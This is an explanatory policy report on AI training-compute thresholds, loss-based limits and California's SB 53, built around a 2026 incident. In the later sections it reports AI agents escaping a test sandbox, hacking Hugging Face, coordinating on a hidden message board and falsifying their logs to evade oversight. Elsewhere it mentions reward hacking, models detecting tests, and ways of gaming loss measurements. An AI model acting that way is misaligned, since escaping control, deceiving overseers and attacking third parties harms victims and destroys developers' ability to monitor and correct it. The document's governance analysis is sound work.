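On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company needs to train its models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

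President Biden's executive order on AI set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and the newer AI laws of California and New York use the same figure. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would still cover many of these models. But under the American threshold, a developer could have one of the most capable models in the world and fall outside the rule.

### What the statement left out

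McCandlish gave no total for any individual model and did not explain the counting method. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that a follow-up message had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which can make a twofold difference on the same chips, or how it counted distillation. If it followed the EU's guidelines, a small model's total would leave out the operations that went into any larger model it learned to imitate.

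The word "most" also matters, because Anthropic sells models of several sizes. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers, the work of about 50,000 H100 chips. After the statement, Nesov cut the guess to about 25,000 chips and supposed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers instead. These are a forum commenter's calculations, but estimates for models whose training details are secret often rest on this kind of reasoning.

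Our World in Data, a research statistics website, reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. If Fable 5.1 was trained below 10^26 operations, Anthropic got almost the same score with about a ninth of the operations, or fewer. But Fable 5.1 may be one of the exceptions trained above that threshold. The Astra figure is also an outsider's estimate, like the estimates for Claude that McCandlish said were too high.

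AI companies usually keep these totals secret from competitors, but McCandlish said the issue had become important enough to disclose something. The statement also advertises Anthropic's efficiency, which McCandlish believes is better than its rivals'. But Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have had good reason to keep quiet.

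### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for how well the developer used them:

E = C × A

C is the nominal compute, the raw count of operations. A is the efficiency gain since a chosen reference date, measured as how many times more operations the methods of that date would have needed to produce an equally good model. At the reference date, A is 1.

Suppose one developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and 2024 is the reference date, so the model's effective compute is also 3 × 10^26. In 2026 another developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, using methods that are five times as efficient, so its effective compute is 4 × 10^26. The newer model should be the stronger of the two, but a rule with a threshold of 10^26 nominal operations covers only the older one.

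A fixed threshold therefore becomes looser every year that methods improve. The table assumes that A triples each year after a regulator sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

| Years since the regulator set the line | A | Effective compute of a model just under the line | Nominal line needed to keep the original strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
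| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The Biden administration set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If A has tripled every year since then, a developer can now stay just under it and train a model that would have taken about 2.7 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods. To keep covering models of the original strength, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold to the EU's level after about two years.

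The CFTC's economists made a similar adjustment when they converted swaps of different lengths into five-year equivalents, and they could calculate each conversion from the contract's terms. There is no such formula for A, so someone has to run experiments to find it, and usually only the developer knows the details of the latest training methods.

Some of the compute that raises A never appears in C. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also discussed training compute on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and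 reinforcement learning need huge amounts of it. The EU's count can leave out failed experiments, so a company could use 10^27 operations learning how to train models with less compute, and then train a very strong model that it reports at 9 × 10^25.

### How fast methods improve

To measure A, researchers train models of several sizes with the older methods and plot how the loss falls as the number of operations rises. They use this curve to estimate how many operations the older methods would need to match the new model's loss, then compare that number with the operations used to train the new model.

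In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the operations needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, so A grew a little under threefold a year. The halving time could plausibly have been anywhere from about fourteen months to about five, which would put the yearly growth between 1.8-fold and about fivefold.

More recent figures are often higher but rougher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year at AI companies. One informal analysis implied that the cost of matching older models' scores with newer models fell 16- to 26-fold a year at some levels of ability. That range probably overestimates A, because newer models are more likely to have practised on questions like those in the tests, or to have had extra training in reasoning.

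At a tenfold gain each year, a fixed 10^26 line would become 1,000 times looser in three years, compared with 27 times at a threefold gain. Kaplan says that better algorithms have recently contributed more to capability than extra compute has, but neither he nor McCandlish gave a yearly rate.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures in which mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer that tested the method only at the smaller scale would report a gain of just 10%.

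Experiments also suggest that methods for training small models have improved much more slowly than the usual estimates imply. In 2025 researchers at MIT tested the main innovations of the previous decade in small training runs. These innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, while earlier work had put the total gain in the tens of thousands. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the run.

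Davidson also shows that a company can calculate its yearly gain in two reasonable ways. Suppose it trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25, and estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. One way gives a gain of 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the old budget of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain is only a factor of 2.5. With 2025 as the reference date, the big 2026 model has an effective compute of 10^26 by the first calculation and 7.5 × 10^25 by the second. A law that applied above 9 × 10^25 effective operations would cover the big model under the first calculation but not under the second.

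Davidson prefers the second calculation for judging whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly with a fixed stock of chips. A regulator would probably want the first, because it describes the model the developer actually built. But the first depends on how the 2025 methods would have performed with 10^26 operations, ten times more than the company used in 2025. The company would have to use that much compute to find out, or estimate the answer by extending the curve and assuming it keeps its shape.

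The choice of reference date also causes a problem. If an old method stops improving beyond a certain size, no number of operations would let it match a new model, so A would have no finite value. A regulator could move the reference date forward every few years, but would then have to convert the old threshold into the new units.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it falls when a developer uses more operations or uses them better. A regulator who knows a model's loss doesn't need to work out A.

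To calculate loss, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen before. For each token, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these numbers. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 40%, its loss would be 0.92, and at 50% it would be 0.69. Researchers also express loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

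Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare perplexity with one another and use it in shared safety standards, and that this matters more than the help the figures would give competitors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes the plan, in which each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a particular milestone.

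机器之心 lists several reasons Pachocki gave for choosing loss. Loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do once models get nearly every question right. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry its own risks.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

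OpenAI's loss has also begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would need about 17 months to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the older rate, but about two and a half months at the newer one, which doesn't leave much time to reach a monitoring milestone.

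This surprised people who had expected pretraining to matter less. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their laws on larger pretraining runs just as this approach seemed to be "hitting a wall". Developers did turn to other methods, as Caputo said, but pretraining then sped up again.

Some of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code, so they may have improved more on this test than on text in general. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that this or something similar had distorted the curve, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared models that anyone can download on code, web pages and other texts. The three sets of results agreed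 closely, which is some evidence against the worry, although none of these models was OpenAI's.

### Comparing loss between developers

Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model, in 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's run from 0.99 to 0.73. Each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Anthropic's lower figures don't show that its models predict text better. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

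One reason, which Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, a total of 225. Another divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.10 per token, a total of 220. The second model predicts the passage slightly better but has a higher loss per token. Dividing both totals by the number of characters would fix this. Ivanov made a correction of this kind, and a common limit would need one too.

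A common limit would also need a common test text that no developer had trained on. Developers would have to keep replacing it, because a text on the internet today may be in next year's training data.

Even a common test wouldn't show which loss is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Anyone who sets a limit at a loss of 0.70 therefore has to guess what a model at 0.69 could do.

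### Capability gains that loss misses

Kaplan welcomed the release of OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's in return, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning.

To show this, Kaplan used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives scores on this type of scale of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (2025). The table gives Kaplan's figures as 机器之心 reports them. The losses are comparable only within each company.

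| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |

The three Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but the last scores about ten points higher than the first. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher.

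Loss is still informative about capability. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and most of that gain probably came from its stronger pretraining. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. The notional amount of a credit default swap sets an upper bound on exposure but no lower bound, and an upper bound is more useful for a safety limit.

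Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would miss. The sample was 19 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models, which were trained to work through problems step by step and released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicted each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

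If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else. Ivanov concedes that the result may not carry over, but adds that halving the pace might be worthwhile, or even about right.

The capability index could also exaggerate how much reinforcement learning has improved models in general if it consists mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that scores on three of the four measures it studied have risen two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. Those three leaned towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts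 at each problem and no outside tools, though that measure covered a shorter period.

The link between loss and capability has also changed over time. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. METR found that in 2026 loss was falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, without a matching acceleration in capability scores. A regulator who worked out a conversion from loss to capability in 2025 would have had to replace it within a year.

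### Making loss look worse

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could easily manipulate loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to target it. Loss has worked well as a research tool partly because researchers wanted it to be low, but a developer close to a regulatory limit on loss would want its loss to look higher.

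According to 机器之心, a developer could raise a model's measured loss in several ways without making the finished model worse after reinforcement learning. It could change how quickly it reduces the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, at the end of pretraining. It could also train the model partly on some other objective, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. Developers might make such changes for ordinary technical reasons and have no reason to undo them.

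In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could otherwise be very capable. A less conspicuous version would also work. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and 1% of the test tokens are of some minor kind, such as an unusual way of indenting code. If its developer trained it to give these tokens a probability of one in a thousand, rather than the usual one in two, each would add 6.9 to the total loss instead of 0.7. The average loss would rise by 0.062, to about 0.76, which is OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer could then teach the model the missing pattern during fine-tuning.

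Banks had similar freedom in their own risk models, and it could take years to tell an optimistic estimate from a correct one. Loss is easier to check, because an inspector with access to the model could recalculate it on a secret test text. This would catch a false report, but if the developer had really made the model worse at predicting some kinds of text, the inspector would get the same high loss.

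A developer also loses less from manipulation than a bank does. A bank that believes its own low estimates may lend too cheaply and lose money when borrowers default. Kaplan notes that customers don't buy models for their pretraining loss, so a developer loses nothing when that measure gets worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

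Pachocki's plan could include a backstop like banking's output floor and leverage ratio, because the common limits would use other measurements as well as loss. Several of Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone.

### Smaller models with more reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that developers might work around the limit. If it stopped them from improving pretraining, Kaplan expects they would put smaller, cheaper models through much more reinforcement learning. They might even move some ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

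Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or sets of practice tasks. If the reward in one of them is badly designed, intensive training can teach the model to seek a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Kaplan says faulty environments contributed to some of the recent cases in which Anthropic's models misbehaved.

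As evidence, Kaplan gave the results of automated audits that look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. Four Claude models went through the same later training, and the ones with stronger pretraining did better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misaligned behaviour score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
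| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The audits don't test Kaplan's main prediction, because all four models had the same later training. A direct test would be to give a small model far more reinforcement learning until it matched a larger one, and then audit both.

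OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models become harder to monitor as loss falls. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing anything out. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its chain of thought better than earlier models could. Kaplan responds that stronger pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring.

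The disagreement is largely about which stage of training creates more risk, and neither company has published a comparison that would settle it. In the similar dispute over the leverage ratio, Grill and colleagues could examine data from European banks, but nobody has yet tried a limit on loss, so no comparable data exist.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another problem that Anthropic raised. A developer waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, and might then move ahead much faster than before once it met the monitoring milestone. Whether that defeats the limit's purpose depends on how much monitoring improves during the wait.

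### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index that developers calculate after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is meant to address the danger of AI systems improving their successors without human oversight, which both companies say they want to avoid.

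A developer can estimate operations before training starts, and it knows the loss when pretraining ends. It can calculate the capability score only when the model is finished, and by then it may already be using the model for its own research. Kaplan therefore supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic had already said on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

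Outsiders would also need access to unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the index, its strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and test such models with access similar to that of their own staff.

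## The Hugging Face break-in and California's frontier AI law

AI companies use and test their strongest models for some time before releasing them. In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in.

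California already had a law for models like these, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but state officials concluded that it didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed the threshold. The law's text suggests that its definition of a reportable incident was the bigger obstacle.

### Who SB 53 applies to

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25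 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model, though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the definition has no rules for synthetic data or distillation.

A frontier developer is a company that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute on a frontier model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it using another 10^24 operations. The result seems to count as a frontier model, but the startup is not a frontier developer, so it has no duties under the law. The EU's one-third test would exempt the startup too.

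The law defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes, with a summary of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
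| Send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |

The revenue test reflects some of the usage that a count of training compute leaves out, because a company that sells access to its models usually earns more when customers run more copies. It misses the copies that a company runs for itself, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

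New York's law also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Illinois's law has the same main parts, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces both states' laws to California's.

### What a developer has to report

The incidents a developer has to report depend partly on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

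The second is a critical safety incident, of which there are four kinds. A developer must report one to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state keeps these reports out of public records, but starting in 2027 it will publish an anonymized summary each year. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

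### The break-in

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It turned off the safety filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems, and confined them to a sandbox, a test environment with no direct route to the internet. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI hadn't released, found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and got into its internal systems.

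Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Its staff stopped the intrusion themselves, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

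The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so the full number of agents may have been higher. The researchers agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been good enough. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems, and Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

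### Which test failed

At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the 10^26-operation compute threshold or the amount of harm. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make companies report every cybersecurity incident. That explanation concerns the type of incident, not the model's size.

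The law's four kinds of critical safety incident give a clearer answer:

| What a developer has to report | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a frontier model's weights (its parameters), and this results in death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but nothing suggests 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
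| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind of incident is the closest match, because the agents left each other hidden messages and falsified their logs. The law's exception for evaluations applies only to this kind, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to hide what they were doing from OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

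The deception would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't define how much higher. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without supervision seems like fairly good evidence of such a risk, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that nothing about the attack pointed to 50 deaths. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

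McCandlish's explanation could still be correct, because all four kinds of incident have to involve a frontier model. If none of OpenAI's models had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, the company would have had nothing to report, however much damage they did. IT之家 reports McCandlish's claim that the incident fell outside the rules because they rely only on this threshold. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use, so the claim can't be based on Anthropic's knowledge of OpenAI's compute.

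OpenAI keeps those figures secret and has not said which unreleased model was involved. In August it described GPT-6 Astra as an upcoming model, and Epoch AI estimates Astra at more than nine times the threshold. If Astra was the unreleased model and the estimate is even roughly right, at least one of the models was far above the threshold.

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which may support McCandlish. Mission Local took her to be talking about the seriousness of incidents, though the remark makes more sense if she meant compute. But the estimates that Kumar and Manning cite put two models above 10^26 by April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law.

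### The state's review

In September, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the background, including AI agents that had worked together to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency wrote the review with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and published it on 18 November.

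The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to accept independent testing during training, development and use. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incident and be able to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

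These headline recommendations don't include a lower training threshold, and the one that deals directly with missed reports is about which kinds of incident count. That fits the text of the law. If the legislature had only lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the break-in would still have failed the first three tests, because nobody was hurt, and the fourth would have been as arguable as before. If the legislature had instead kept the threshold at 10^26 and included break-ins in the definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report as long as one of its models was above the threshold.

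The test based on type of harm therefore failed most clearly. The size test may have failed too, and the proposal for standards that apply to every company suggests that the state doesn't want every rule to depend on size.

The reporting rule mostly covers losses that have already happened. Under a similar rule for derivatives, a supervisor would have heard from AIG only after it paid claims on its swaps, long after the collateral calls began. The break-in was a warning about what such agents could do to a hospital or a power company, but it happened to hit a business that noticed quickly and could defend itself.

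SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." This review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident." The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. A count of training operations does well on the first two criteria, but less well on the third while developers keep their totals secret.

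### Requests to change the law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

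OpenAI did not ask for a lower compute threshold. Its definition would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" means that nobody would have to be hurt first. But the definition is still narrow, and it probably wouldn't cover a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That model doesn't seem to have got past anybody's security except OpenAI's.

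The request could also help OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed "meaningful compute". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that smaller competitors may not be able to absorb such costs. This doesn't make a new rule bad, but it is a reason to look closely at how the rule treats small developers.

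Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost. If Wiener is right that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, at least one of OpenAI's models must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold wasn't why SB 53 didn't cover it. But Wiener may not know OpenAI's training totals any better than McCandlish does.

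In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would reduce the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 to one. That change alone wouldn't have covered the break-in, which injured nobody, but the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. It would also apply to more companies, a change Wiener supports.

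### What a training count leaves out

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, the state would have learned very little about the danger from the law's compute threshold, because the total compute used in training was the same whether OpenAI ran one agent or 1,200.

To see how many copies a developer can run, suppose it trains a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days. All the inputs in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real company. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer's hardware has to perform

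10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6) = about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

This would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of the European Commission's figure for their peak speed. After training, the developer can run the model on the same chips. If each copy needs 10^15 operations a second, the chips can run about 11,600 copies at once.

If those copies work around the clock, they put in about 278,000 hours a day, about as much as 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts. In the next 100 days they use another 10^26 operations, none of which count toward the training total. The 1,200 agents that METR counted would use only about a tenth of this hardware.

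The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute each one needs. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters used per token | Tokens a second, per copy | Operations a second, per copy | Copies on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 | 10^15 | 11,600 |
| 1 trillion | 50 | 10^14 | 116,000 |
| 100 billion | 50 | 10^13 | 1.16 million |

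The actual numbers would be lower, because chips running models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and agents have to read text as well as write it. But a developer could run thousands of copies even if the second row were ten times too high.

More copies don't make a model any smarter, but they give it more chances. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company's systems. A single agent will almost certainly fail. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

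1 − 0.999^1200 = about 70%

Real agents aren't independent. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things and fail in the same places, which makes the true figure lower. A shared message board raises it, because once one agent has found a way in, the others can follow.

A developer can also use more compute on each task, for example by having the model reason for longer, or by making ten attempts and keeping the best. With ten attempts per problem, the 11,600 copies could work on 1,160 problems at a time. Using more compute per task often greatly improves performance on hard problems, although the model and its total training compute stay the same.

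The copies' access to other systems matters at least as much. An agent with a network connection and software tools can carry out an attack that a model in a chat window could only explain to a person. OpenAI's agents did their damage only after they got a connection they weren't supposed to have.

OpenAI also deliberately made the models more dangerous by turning off their safety filters for the test. It had good reason to, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, but the change greatly increased the risk without any further training.

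### Exposure and collateral

The closest match to exposure in finance is the number of model copies, the compute each one spends on a task, and its tools and network access, because these affect how much damage a developer's systems could do if something went wrong. Safety filters, monitoring and sandboxes are more like collateral, because they reduce the potential damage without changing the nominal compute.

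Suppose, again for illustration, that the developer divides its 11,600 copies like this:

| Use | Copies | Network access | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 10,000 | No | On |
| Writing software for staff | 400 | Yes | On |
| Taking a hacking test in a sandbox | 1,200 | No, if the sandbox works | Off |

All three groups run the same model, so the training total is 10^26 operations for each. Most of the compute goes to the customers' questions, but a regulator worried about break-ins should look at the hacking test first. AIG's supervisor had the same problem, because the total for the company's swaps didn't show which ones were dangerous.

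In the last row, the filters are off and the copies are trying to hack, so the sandbox is the only safeguard. If it fails, the 1,200 copies go from the safest group to the most dangerous.

The comparison with collateral is weaker in three ways. The first is that nobody could have known beforehand how many of OpenAI's agents the sandbox would keep from getting out, whereas a bank holding $500,000 in cash knows how much of its loss the cash will cover.

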